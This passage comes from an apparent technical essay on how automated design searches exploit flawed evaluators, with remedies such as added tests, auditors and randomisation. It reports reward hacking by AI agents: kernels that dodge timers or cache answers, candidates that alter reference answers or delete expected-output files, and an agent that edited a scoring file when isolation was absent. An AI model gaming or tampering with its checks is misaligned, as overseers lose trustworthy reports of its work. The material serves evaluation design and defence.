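Other exploits interfere with the timing. A graphics chip can work through several queues at once, but a simple timer covers only the main one. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) shows a kernel that moves its work to a second queue, so the timer measures little more than the time needed to start it. The work finishes after the timer stops but before the correctness check. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports agents that calculated the answer once and returned a stored copy during every timed run. The benchmark now changes the inputs at random and clears the chip's cache before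 each timed run. In *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a model wrote code that used a training-mode setting to skip its own kernel. The training system now rejects any candidate that never runs a kernel of the required type.

Several teams found exploits of the same few kinds, which suggests that speed scores push models towards them. Each fix blocks a known trick, but a kernel can pass all these checks and still be of little use in a complete AI model. An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, included as an appendix to *SpecBench*, measured this. Agents sped up kernels for 43 tasks, and the researchers then put each kernel into a full training program. In 73.8 per cent of cases, the kernel was faster by itself but either failed in the training program or did not speed up training.

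The study counts all of these cases as reward hacking, which is too broad because it groups fake kernels that return zeros with real improvements that barely affect training time. If a kernel takes up 1 per cent of the training time, doubling its speed cuts that time by only about 0.5 per cent, which normal variation in the timing could hide.

The gap between the share of tasks with a faster kernel and the share with faster training also widened with more search, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Even if many of the kernels were legitimate, most of the score gained in later steps was of no use in training.

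## Case reports from automated design

Unlike a benchmark, which can count how often a search goes wrong, a case report describes a single search that returned something nobody expected and tries to explain why. If the explanation is good, one case is enough to prove that an evaluator can lead to a defect in that way, but not to show how common this is.

Two papers collect many such cases. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 stories, chosen from 90 submitted by researchers who run evolutionary searches. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 from machine learning, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved.

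These collections include only results that somebody noticed, understood and thought worth telling, and nobody counted the searches that went as planned. A robot that walks on its elbows is easier to notice and more interesting to report than a strut that has lost its safety margin but looks like any other. Exploits may therefore make up a larger share of these collections than of a random sample of defects.

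### A circuit evolved on a real chip

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) ran an evolutionary search directly on hardware for a circuit that could distinguish square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz. The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire. The search used a 10 × 10 corner of it, and 1,800 bits set what each cell calculated and where it sent its signals. Many people thought the task was impossible. The circuit had no clock and no parts outside the chip, so it had no obvious way to time the tones. A signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, but one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

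Each generation had 50 candidates. For each one, a computer configured the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order and measured the average output voltage. The score was the absolute difference between the averages for the two tones. The search ran for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

This search did not use a simulator, but measurement errors could still mislead it. The instrument that averaged the voltage responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a useless circuit that copied its input to its output received a small score, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson added two constants to the scoring formula to reduce their score to zero.

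By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. It had also reversed, from mostly high for the slower tone at generation 1,400 to low for that tone by generation 2,800. The score did not depend on the sign of the difference, so the two versions scored the same, like the mirror-image brackets. This reversal is the clearest example of free drift in the case, although it may have come along with another change that raised the score.

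### What the circuit depended on

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every connection that could lead to the output, which left about half the cells. He then looked for the largest set of cells that he could hold at constant values without affecting the circuit's behaviour. The circuit needed only 32 cells, and some of these had no path to the output. Holding one such cell constant badly damaged performance, although no other cell read its value. He suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

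The circuit worked across the 10-degree temperature range that the chip had experienced during the search, centred on about 31 °C. At 43 °C and 23.5 °C, the output flickered for one of the tones. The circuit's only reference for time was the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

In the best-known claim about the circuit, Lehman and colleagues write that it exploited manufacturing peculiarities of one particular chip. Thompson suspected this, but the only move he reported in his 1996 tests was to a different region of the same chip. There the best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, while another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect. After 100 more generations, the search again found a perfect circuit. These results show that the original circuit depended on its exact location, but not how it would have performed on a second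 chip.

Tolerating heat and small differences in silicon did not raise a circuit's score, and it is hard to say why the circuit lacked this tolerance. Tolerance might use up resources, such as cells that the circuit needed to tell the tones apart. Or tolerant circuits might score just as well but be much rarer. The quick recovery in the new region weakly supports the second explanation, since it shows that other circuits could do the job there, but not that one circuit could do it everywhere. Thompson planned to score each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, an early proposal for varying conditions that an evaluator would otherwise hold fixed.

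Another hardware search had a plainer fault in its score, which did not depend on where a circuit's signal came from. Dharna and colleagues recount how Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, on a board without capacitors. The best circuits scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that their frequency jumped about. The circuits were radio receivers that used the board's metal tracks as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. Those signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds that the evaluator sampled.

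### Drift and the search's own habits

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. A well-known solution connects each light sensor to the opposite wheel, so that the robot steers gently. Many of their robots instead approached the light by spinning in loops. According to Lehman and colleagues, a very large share of the possible controllers produce spinning, and only a tiny share have the delicate balance needed for gentle steering.

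That fits the encoding route, as with the common RNA structures. But the common design was also a good one. The spinning robots worked at speeds where the standard design failed, coped better with differences between individual robots and got stuck in corners less often. Since the search tested physical robots, some of these advantages may have raised the score, which could also explain why the design was common.

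Some of Peter Krcah's simulated swimming creatures had a tiny fin with no apparent function. It had begun as a large block that appeared early in the search and later interfered with swimming. The mutation operator could alter body parts but never delete them, so the encoding kept the block in the design while selection for swimming speed shrank it to the smallest permitted size and moved it to where it did least harm.

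In genetic programming, where a search evolves computer programs, the programs tend to accumulate code that does nothing, even though it doesn't affect their score. This growth is known as bloat. Suppose a program has 20 working instructions, and each of its offspring has one randomly chosen instruction changed. If the program also has 20 useless instructions, half of its offspring keep all their working code. With 180, nine tenths do. Bloated programs therefore leave more undamaged offspring, although they score no higher than short programs with the same working code.

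Bloat does not fit exactly into any of the routes in the theory sections' table. It comes from how the search copies designs, and keeping programs short need not lower the best attainable score. Thompson thought the same pressure might explain why so few cells of his circuit mattered. In a grid of fixed size, having fewer working parts is the way to protect them from mutation.

### Thick lenses and strained coils

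Lehman and colleagues describe a lens system, found by evolutionary search, that beat the best earlier designs by a factor of two. One of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which the specification allowed because it set no limit on thickness.

Thickness probably improved the optics, in which case thinner lenses would have scored lower. But thickness might also have drifted upwards because nothing limited it. Rerunning the search with a thickness limit would show how much of the twofold improvement depended on the thick glass.

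In another case, researchers did run such a test, for practical reasons. A tokamak is a machine that holds very hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. Google DeepMind trained a neural network to control the coils of a tokamak in Switzerland, and early controllers kept the plasma stable, which surprised the physicists. But one controller used coils that the builders had installed for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, recalls that the physicists asked the team not to use this strategy again.

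The team retrained the controller without those coils, and the new controller also kept the plasma stable, so good control did not require the strain. But without both controllers' scores, we can't tell whether the extra coils gave a small advantage, which would make the strain a distortion, or were one of several equally good methods.

### A gene that was hard to remove

The best evidence for correlation comes from Aevol, a simulation of evolving organisms. The organisms could secrete a molecule that helped all their neighbours, but making it reduced their own fitness. The researchers kept this penalty low until secretion had evolved, then raised it. Most populations soon stopped secreting. A few kept secreting, and did so consistently when the researchers repeated the second stage many times from the same starting population.

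In those populations, the gene for secretion often overlapped with a gene that the organism needed for its metabolism. A mutation that removed the secretion gene usually damaged the metabolic gene too. Selection worked against secretion, but the encoding tied secretion to a function that selection favoured. The bracket's arm and its cable slot were linked in much the same way.

Because of the repeats, the explanation for this case is better supported than most of the others. But the repeats agreed partly because they shared a starting point, as the BERT models did.

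### Exploits, and scores that measure the wrong thing

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them by their average speed over the ground. Instead of walking, they grew tall and stiff and fell over. The score ranked them wrongly because it measured speed when Sims wanted walking. The simulation modeled their falling speed correctly, so this wasn't an exploit in the strict sense. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

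Krcah later used a different simulator and also got creatures that scored well at jumping by toppling over. Dharna and colleagues mention closely related results from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Because separate search methods produced similar behaviour, the evidence that such scores favour these designs is stronger than any single case would provide.

Nick Cheney and colleagues' soft robots exploited an error in the simulator. To save time, the simulator took larger time steps when a robot had fewer cells. The score did not depend on the number of cells, but the search returned robots with only a few. Between two large steps, a robot's lowest cells sank into the ground, and the simulator then pushed them out with a strong force. This gave the robot free energy, which made it vibrate forward. The error grew as the number of cells fell, which drove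 the search towards small bodies. Among other changes, the researchers raised the minimum size.

A flaw in an evaluator can go unnoticed until a better search method exposes it. One standard task in the dungeon game NetHack is to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. An AI agent passed this task in 40 per cent of its attempts without leaving the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which made other monsters change their appearance at random, and the scoring program counted one that looked like the Oracle as the real character. Earlier methods had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that their agent did because it explored more of the game.

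Learned evaluators have similar weaknesses. Rainbow Teaming builds a collection of prompts that cause a chatbot to give unsafe answers. At first, it scored each prompt by a trained classifier's estimate of the probability that the chatbot's answer was unsafe. The search drifted towards prompts so unlike normal text that they disrupted the classifier as well as the chatbot. The classifier began to label safe answers as unsafe, and the collection filled with prompts that did not cause unsafe answers.

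The team replaced the classifier with a judge that compares candidates instead of scoring them. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the new judge "proved more resilient against this type of reward hacking". This may be because odd wording inflates both candidates' scores equally, which would not affect a comparison. Samvelyan gives no figures for the improvement.

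A system called ACES used one language model to write programming puzzles and a second to label the skills each puzzle required, so that it could collect puzzles for every combination of skills. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed skills the code did not use, and the second model copied those skills into its labels. The researchers stopped this by showing the second model only the code.

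That change made the evaluator coarser. Two puzzles that differ only in their comments now get the same label, whereas before they could get different ones. Most repairs give the evaluator something more to measure, but this one worked by hiding the comments, which should never have affected the result.

### When the surprise is correct

What an evaluator leaves unspecified can also lead to something valuable. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments from the optical parts in his laboratory and calculated their results. He was looking for complex forms of entanglement, the quantum link between particles. He gave the program two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons linked in three ways (both red, both green or both blue, for instance). He therefore expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement, but after a week the program had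 found an arrangement with ten.

Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons, but the simulation contained no rule requiring this. In the program's arrangement, all the photons came from one crystal or all came from the other, and quantum mechanics leaves both possibilities open at once. The crystal of origin provided the extra dimension.

In 1997, Robert Feldt got a result that at first looked much the same. He was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a ship, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They worked by creating forces too large for the computer to store, which the program recorded as zero.

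In both cases, the first sign was a score that seemed too good, and only an explanation could show which result was a discovery and which was an error. Krenn and his supervisor took several days to recognise that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s, which nobody had connected with entanglement. They extended it by hand and found a link between such experiments and graph theory, the mathematics of networks. According to Dharna and colleagues, several groups have since observed some of the predicted effects in the laboratory.

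FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, made a discovery about cap sets with the help of its encoding. Cap sets are sets of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line, and mathematicians want to know how large they can be. A language model wrote short programs that ranked the points, a fixed procedure built a set from each ranking, and the evaluator checked the result.

The score did not depend on how a program was written. But in a variant of the problem, the researchers noticed that some high-scoring code treated certain positions as interchangeable, which revealed a symmetry in the sets. When they restricted the search to symmetrical sets, it found much larger ones, which led to the biggest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on how large cap sets can be. A bias towards simple designs helped because the best sets had short descriptions, though Alex Novikov, one of the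 researchers, says they had not known beforehand whether this was the case.

### Checking a mathematical answer

Exploits occur even in mathematics, where a construction either satisfies the conditions or doesn't. A program has to check the conditions, and the candidates in these searches are also programs, which can interfere with the check. Novikov lists several ways FunSearch's candidates did this. Some returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, and some changed the inputs. One located the stored reference answer and altered it, which made the task easier.

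Lehman and colleagues report a similar case in program repair. One candidate deleted the files that contained the correct outputs, and the scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score. Testing each candidate in a fresh copy of the system would have prevented the deletion from affecting the other candidates' scores.

AlphaEvolve is a later Google DeepMind system that also uses a language model to rewrite programs. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) uses an example about circles to explain how to set up AlphaEvolve's evaluator. The evolving program outputs only the centres. The evaluator rejects malformed answers and calculates the radius itself, sometimes subtracting a small penalty for numerical instability.

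The division of labour matters because computers round numbers, so a checker often has to accept very small violations. Suppose the program also had to state the radius, and the checker let two circles overlap by up to a millionth of a unit. The program could then overstate the radius of any arrangement by half a millionth. A strong enough search would use this allowance in every run, and the result might pass for a new record. One remedy is to subtract half a millionth from each radius before scoring. If the evaluator instead calculates the radius from the centres, the program cannot overstate it, although rounding errors remain.

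Even a correct checker covers only the cases it tests. AlphaEvolve might find a method that works for every problem size in the test set but fails at the next size, just as the rule that every fourth year is a leap year fails in 2100. *Evolving Local Corrections* leaves mathematicians to turn a pattern in the tested cases into a general proof, and to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

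Software can now do some of that work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which reports on AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, includes an example that runs from discovering a construction to formalising the result, though it says this is possible only in rare cases so far. The paper expresses the hope that AlphaEvolve will eventually supply a proof with each construction, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it. Such a proof would leave no numerical tolerance to exploit, but someone would still have to check that it proves the intended statement.

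## Remedy trials: held-out and added tests

When no proof is available, the usual remedy is to add tests. Recording a new pass/fail result alongside the old score lets the evaluator distinguish more designs, but only by the property the new test measures. For example, testing whether the fitter can reach the bolts separates the two mirror-image brackets, but it gives the engineer no information about buckling unless brackets that block the fitter also tend to buckle.

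### How many flawed designs get through

Suppose each of 20 independent tests catches a flaw with probability 0.1. A flawed design passes all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Passing them all is therefore useful evidence about a single design. If the engineer first gave the design a 50 per cent chance of being flawed, a full pass lowers that chance to about 11 per cent.

The same suite is much less reliable when a search generates the candidates. Out of 1,000 flawed candidates, about 120 pass every test. If the search also finds ten sound designs and all ten pass, a design picked at random from those that pass has only about an 8 per cent chance of being sound.

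It takes 66 such tests to bring the expected number of flawed survivors below one, and each tenfold increase in candidates requires about 22 more. These numbers are manageable, but they hold only if the tests are independent. If all the tests look for the same symptom, which one flawed design in ten shows, each test still catches a tenth of the flawed designs, but it is always the same 100. The other 900 pass however many tests the engineer adds.

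### Target, filter or measurement

These figures assume that the search generates its candidates without seeing the test results. An engineer can use a test in three ways, and the assumption does not hold for the first.

A test is a *target* if its result is part of the score. A flawed design fails two of the 20 tests on average. Suppose the search can change a design's result on one test without affecting the others, and each change has a 90% chance of producing a pass. The search then needs only two or three changes per design, and nearly all 1,000 flawed designs end up passing every test with the flaw still there.

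A test is a *filter* if the engineer runs it on finished designs and discards those that fail. The search can't adapt to it, so the 12 per cent figure holds for each design. But if every design is flawed, an engineer who restarts the search after each failure will accept one after about eight attempts on average.

A test is a *measurement* if its result affects no choice. Examples are the stress tests that D'Amour and colleagues ran and the held-out suites in SpecBench. Only this use gives an unbiased estimate of how the returned design performs on the test, but it doesn't improve the design. An engineer with many tests can divide them among the three uses.

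### How a held-out test leaks

A measurement can become a target even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a held-out set has 1,000 yes/no questions, and a website reports the percentage correct for any list of answers. Someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 lists of random guesses. By luck, each scores a little above or below 50 per cent. They flip every answer in the lists that scored below 50, then take a majority vote of all 100 lists on each question. The vote should score about 60 per cent on the held-out set, or 69 per cent with 400 lists, but it would still score 50 per cent on new questions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions, describes an attack of this kind.

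A team that keeps every change that raises its held-out score does something similar, more slowly. If the team had fixed its list of models in advance, it could correct for the number of comparisons. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that this correction doesn't work when each new model depends on earlier results.

Thresholdout, the proposed remedy, is a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy, and the program compares its average on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the program returns the held-out average with random noise added. The noise, an idea from privacy research, limits how much any answer can depend on a single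 item.

With a held-out set of n items, Thresholdout can answer exponentially many queries in n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit as a weakness and proposes a method that gives only yes/no answers. The limit matters for design search because an aggressive search may overfit on most of its queries.

A second method from Dwork and colleagues limits how much information the answers reveal. If k bits can describe all the answers so far, the analyst can have seen at most 2ᵏ different sets of answers, so the chance of being misled is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be with a fresh test. For example, 1,000 yes/no answers could take 1,000 bits to describe, but if at most five are "no", there are about 8 trillion possible patterns, which take 43 bits. With 10,000 held-out items, the chance that a model chosen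 in advance scores more than 5 percentage points away from its true accuracy is at most about 4 in 10²². For a model chosen using the answers, the bound is 8 trillion times larger, or about 3 in a billion.

Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, is simpler. A competition's leaderboard shows the best score so far, and a new submission changes it only if it beats that score by more than a fixed step. The leaderboard then shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. With a step of 5 percentage points, probably none of the random lists after the first would change the leaderboard, so the attacker would have nothing to combine. After k submissions scored on n held-out items, the error in the published best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With 10,000 held-out items, going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises this bound by about 13 per cent. The guarantee covers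 only the best score, which is often the one that matters in a design search.

All these guarantees stop a search from fitting the chance features of one sample, but they assume that the held-out items are a random sample of the cases that matter. For example, if the held-out items come from the same source as the training data and include no night-time photographs, the protected score won't measure performance on such photographs.

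### Benchmarks that held up

The damage from reuse has often been smaller than this theory suggests. Researchers had reused the test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image collection, for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

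But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with more than one extra point on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test set, the newest models should have gained less on the new test than on the old one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reusing the old test set hadn't caused the drop.

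This is good evidence about people who compare general methods on large test sets, but like the results on accuracy on the line, it is weaker evidence about automated search.

### Eighty times as many tests

EvalPlus added tests to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, to measure what its original tests missed. HumanEval had an average of 9.6 tests per task. One task asks for the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the common elements and then converted them to a set, which doesn't preserve order. It still passed because the results for the few lists tested happened to come out in the right order.

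Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764 tests per task. For each task, ChatGPT wrote about 30 difficult inputs, and a program then randomly altered them to make up to 1,000 more, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. A reference solution provided the expected outputs. They ran the original and enlarged suites on programs written by 26 language models.

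| Model | Original tests | With added tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

GPT-4's score fell because its programs for 20 tasks had passed every original test but were wrong. The ranking also changed. On the original tests, ChatGPT tied with one of the open models and beat the other, but it scored below both once the new tests were added. The margins are small, with ChatGPT and WizardCoder-CodeLlama ending up two tasks apart, but a developer choosing a model by the original scores would have chosen differently.

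The project also found faults in 18 of the original reference solutions. One, meant to check dates, rejected the 31st of every month because it was missing a pair of brackets. A larger test suite that took its expected answers from that solution would have been more likely to reject correct programs.

These models are old, but the tests are still in use. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) uses them to check programs that a model revises over several rounds. It also lists a similar expansion for MBPP, a second set of Python tasks, from 3 tests per task to 105. Because the tests are public, developers can now train on them or use them to select models, so a high score is weaker evidence than it was in 2023.

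### Measuring a suite's resolution

*Mutation testing* estimates how well a test suite can tell a correct program from slightly different ones. A tool makes many copies of the correct program, called mutants, each with one small error, such as "<" changed to "≤". A test "kills" a mutant if the mutant fails it. The estimate is the share of mutants that the suite kills, and each surviving mutant shows a difference that the suite doesn't detect.

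The leap-year rule from the theory sections requires a year to be divisible by 4, and either not divisible by 100 or divisible by 400. The evaluator tested every year from 1901 to 2099. A mutant that changes the 4 to a 5 fails at once. One that changes the 100 to 200 passes all 199 tests, because the only century year among them is 2000, but it fails an added test for 1900. A third mutant, which changes the 400 to 500, passes all of these tests, including the one for 1900, but fails on 1600.

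Some surviving mutants are harmless. Changing the 400 to 16 leaves the answer the same for every year, because a century year is divisible by 16 exactly when it is divisible by 400. No test can detect this mutant, and somebody has to recognise that it isn't a fault.

EvalPlus shows how far this estimate can be trusted. To save computing time, Liu, Xia and colleagues looked for small sets of tests that would be as effective as all 764. Choosing tests that ran the same branches of the reference solution reproduced about a fifth of GPT-4's 12-point fall, and choosing tests that killed the same mutants reproduced just under half. The best single method, choosing tests that caught wrong programs written by other language models, reproduced about four fifths with only 14 tests per task. Small edits to a correct program are therefore a limited substitute for the mistakes a search makes. Engineers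 can collect flawed designs from earlier searches and check that a new suite rejects them.

*Property-based testing* is a way to raise resolution without writing out expected answers. The programmer states something that must be true for all inputs, and a tool tries many random inputs to find an exception. Koen Claessen and John Hughes made the method popular with their tool QuickCheck in 2000.

For leap years, one such property is that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 of them. The wrong rule "divisible by four" gives 100, so it fails whichever year the tool starts from. Comparing single years with a reference solution would be much less efficient, because the two rules disagree about only 3 years in 400, and a test of 100 random years would miss the fault 47 per cent of the time. Some true properties would not reveal the fault at all. For example, a year and the year 400 years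 later must get the same answer, but the wrong rule also satisfies this for every input.

### A perfect security score

A harness is the code around a language model, including its prompts, tools and checks. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) ran searches in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a harness for coding tasks. The evaluator ran ordinary tests on the resulting code, then attacked it with a known exploit. The search used 30 tasks. Another 30 held-out tasks involved the same types of crash, and a further 30 involved types absent from the search tasks.

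In one variant, the model that rewrote the harness could read the evaluator's raw error output, and the search accepted any new version that passed at least as many ordinary tests as before. The winning harness produced code that passed both the function and security tests 100 per cent of the time, compared with 46.7 per cent for the original harness on the same tasks. When the researchers inspected that code, they found it was not secure. They describe the harness's transferred security as "nothing", but they base this on inspection and give no held-out score.

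The search had not tampered with the evaluator, which ran in an isolated container and was restored from a protected copy after every change. In a separate trial without these protections, the agent edited the scoring file, and the reported scores were all 100 per cent. A search therefore needs both held-out tasks and isolation, because they guard against different failures.

The held-out scores for other methods show the same problem in a milder form. One of them, DGM, which combined function and security in a single score, raised security from 56.7 to 76.7 per cent on the search tasks but left it at 46.7 per cent on the unfamiliar crash types. Some of its harnesses treated every fault as the same kind, such as reading past the end of a text buffer, because that kind was common in the 30 search tasks.

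Yu and colleagues' own method gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20 points on the unfamiliar ones. It scores each objective separately and includes a step that looks for task-specific code and makes it more general. One task is worth 3.3 points in a single run, and the researchers averaged three runs, so small differences mean little. Their harness's rate of producing working, secure code was 10 points higher on the held-out tasks with familiar crash types than on the tasks it was optimised for, probably because of which tasks were chosen.

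They also use a language model to judge whether each edit is too specific. They propose to test this judge with a method similar to mutation testing, in which they plant known faults in real harnesses, such as code that runs only for listed tasks, and add edits that look suspicious but are harmless. They acknowledge that this can measure only whether the judge detects the kinds of fault they thought of.

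### Adding tests during the search

Jitskit, described in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), turns newly found flaws into tests while the search is still running. It uses a coding agent to write key-value stores, which are simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. Candidates must pass a correctness suite and are then scored on operations per second. Every few rounds, a second agent, the auditor, reads the code, looks for shortcuts and writes tests that all later candidates must pass.

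In one 50-round run, the workload came from a real cache at Meta, and the keys happened to be closely packed whole numbers. The agent used each key directly as a position in an array. This was fast, but with text keys or widely spaced numbers, different keys would collide and the store would return wrong data. The auditor added a test that reran the suite with the keys scrambled in an order the agent couldn't see. The agent then had to write a proper lookup method, which reduced the speed by 17 per cent.

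That loss is the result of a forcing check, and it suggests that the shortcut was a directional distortion. Whether it was also a defect depends on how the design will be used. If the real keys will always be closely packed numbers, the shortcut is a sensible specialisation, and Liu, Krentsel and colleagues recommend writing that assumption into the specification instead of adding the test.

Other faults were so rare that finding them took a very large number of test reads. One version sometimes returned a value that another part of the program was halfway through overwriting. Ten reviews of the code missed this fault. The suite found it three times in 675 million reads, or about once in 225 million. At that rate, a test with a million reads would miss it more than 99 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once takes about 675 million reads.

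One candidate stored no values. The benchmark calculated each value from its key, so the program kept only one bit per key to record whether the key existed, and calculated the value when needed. It ran 37 times as fast, and reading the code did not reveal the shortcut. A similar version kept a short prefix of each value and recalculated the rest, which went unnoticed until a person became suspicious of a sixfold jump in speed. One fix was to add a random tag to the values in each run, so that a program could return them only by storing them.

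The finished stores passed every test, including the auditor's, and beat the best existing system on all 18 specifications, by up to 4.6 times. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues then checked them against what a company would need in practice. None of them reclaimed space from deleted data, because the benchmark lasted 30 seconds and the storage never filled up. Several would eventually shut down at a fixed limit, and one would silently overwrite old keys. Another discarded new data in a situation described in a code comment as "extremely rare". FASTER, one of the systems they beat, reclaims space continuously, so part of the stores' speed advantage may come from not doing this.

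The trial doesn't isolate the auditor's contribution, because the same coding agent without Jitskit, which took shortcuts on several specifications, also lacked Jitskit's planning and feedback. The auditor accounted for about 1 per cent of the cost of a 79-dollar run. A longer test would reveal most of the stores' remaining faults, and a test that fills the storage would be an obvious next addition. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues think that more testing may not be enough for rare paths that the suite seldom reaches and the score rewards skipping, and that some form of formal verification is probably necessary.

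## Remedy trials: randomising what the evaluator does not model

When the auditor in the Jitskit trial scrambled the keys, it changed a condition that had been the same in every run. This stopped the agent's shortcut from working without testing for a new quality. A simulator holds many conditions fixed, such as the friction of a floor or the length of a time step, and a search can rely on any of them. Engineers can discourage this by changing such conditions at random from one trial to the next.

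### Jakobi's two conditions

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, tried to explain when a robot controller that evolved in a simulation will work on a real robot. The programmer chooses which interactions between the robot and its surroundings to model, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. Jakobi calls these interactions the *base set*, and the parts of the simulation that represent them *base-set features*. The simulation also has *implementation features*, which exist only in the simulator because the programmer has to fill in what the base set leaves out.

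For example, a programmer may know that a camera pixel pointed at a black wall reads somewhere between 0 and 13, but not how the readings are distributed. The simulator still has to return a number. If it always returns 7, a controller may come to depend on that value. The range is a base-set feature, and the value 7 is an implementation feature.

According to Jakobi, a controller will transfer to the real robot if it is both *base set exclusive*, meaning it depends on no implementation features, and *base set robust*, meaning it tolerates the errors in the base-set features. He counts a transfer as successful if the real robot performs the task reliably, even if it moves differently from the simulated one.

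The second condition comes close to restating what success means, and Jakobi concedes that he can't say much more in general, because controllers can cope with errors in so many ways. The part that experiments can test is his method for making a search meet both conditions:

1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the task, and model it.
2. Vary every implementation feature at random between trials, so much that only controllers that ignore these features score well every time.
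3. Vary every base-set feature between trials, by enough to cover the likely errors in the model but not so much that no controller succeeds.

Jakobi argued that a simulation's accuracy hardly matters if the variation is wide enough to cover its errors. Most roboticists had tried to make their simulations as accurate as possible.

### When a quirk stops paying

Suppose one controller relies on a quirk of the simulator. It scores 1 in trials where the quirk holds and 0 in the others. A second controller does not rely on the quirk and scores 0.95 every time. If the quirk always holds, the search returns the first controller, which then fails on the real robot. If we randomise the quirk so that it holds in a fraction p of trials, the first controller averages p, and the search returns the second controller when p is below 0.95.

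In practice, a fraction just below 0.95 isn't low enough, because each controller gets only a few trials. With p at 0.9, the quirk holds in all ten of ten trials about 35 per cent of the time, giving the first controller a perfect score. A search that tests each controller once and keeps the best will therefore often keep the wrong one, an example of the optimiser's curse. With a second set of ten trials, the chance that both scores are perfect is 12 per cent. With p at 0.5, the chance of a perfect score in a single set is only 1 in 1,024.

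A controller can also rely on the quirk partly. Suppose it scores 1 when the quirk holds and b when it doesn't. It beats the second controller on average only if

b > (0.95 − p)/(1 − p).

When p is 0.9, b only has to be above 0.5, so a controller can lose almost half its score without the quirk and still win. When p is 0.5, b has to be above 0.9. Varying the quirk more therefore limits how badly the winner can perform without it, provided the search has found the second controller.

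In this example, varying the quirk lowers the best attainable score from 1 to 0.95, so the controller's reliance on it was a directional distortion. If another controller could score 1 without the quirk, the two would tie while the quirk was fixed, and which one the search returned would depend on its starting point and encoding. Any variation in the quirk would then favour the controller that doesn't need it, but a quirk that fails in one trial in 100 would affect only about a tenth of ten-trial evaluations.

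### Too little noise and too much

Two years earlier, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey had tested how much noise a simulation should contain. They built a simulation of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot about 6 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors, using measurements of the real robot. They evolved neural networks to control it in two tasks, which were to keep moving without hitting obstacles and to drive towards a lamp.

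For each task they ran the search five times with no noise, five with as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, and five with double that. They then loaded the evolved controllers onto the robot. They scored each controller out of ten for how well it behaved in simulation, and again out of ten for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulated behaviour.

| Task | Noise in simulation | Average mark for behaviour | Average mark for match |
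|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Seeking light | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Seeking light | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Across both tasks, the match averaged 7.9 with realistic noise and 5.9 with none. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the researchers scored the match subjectively, and they had an interest in the result.

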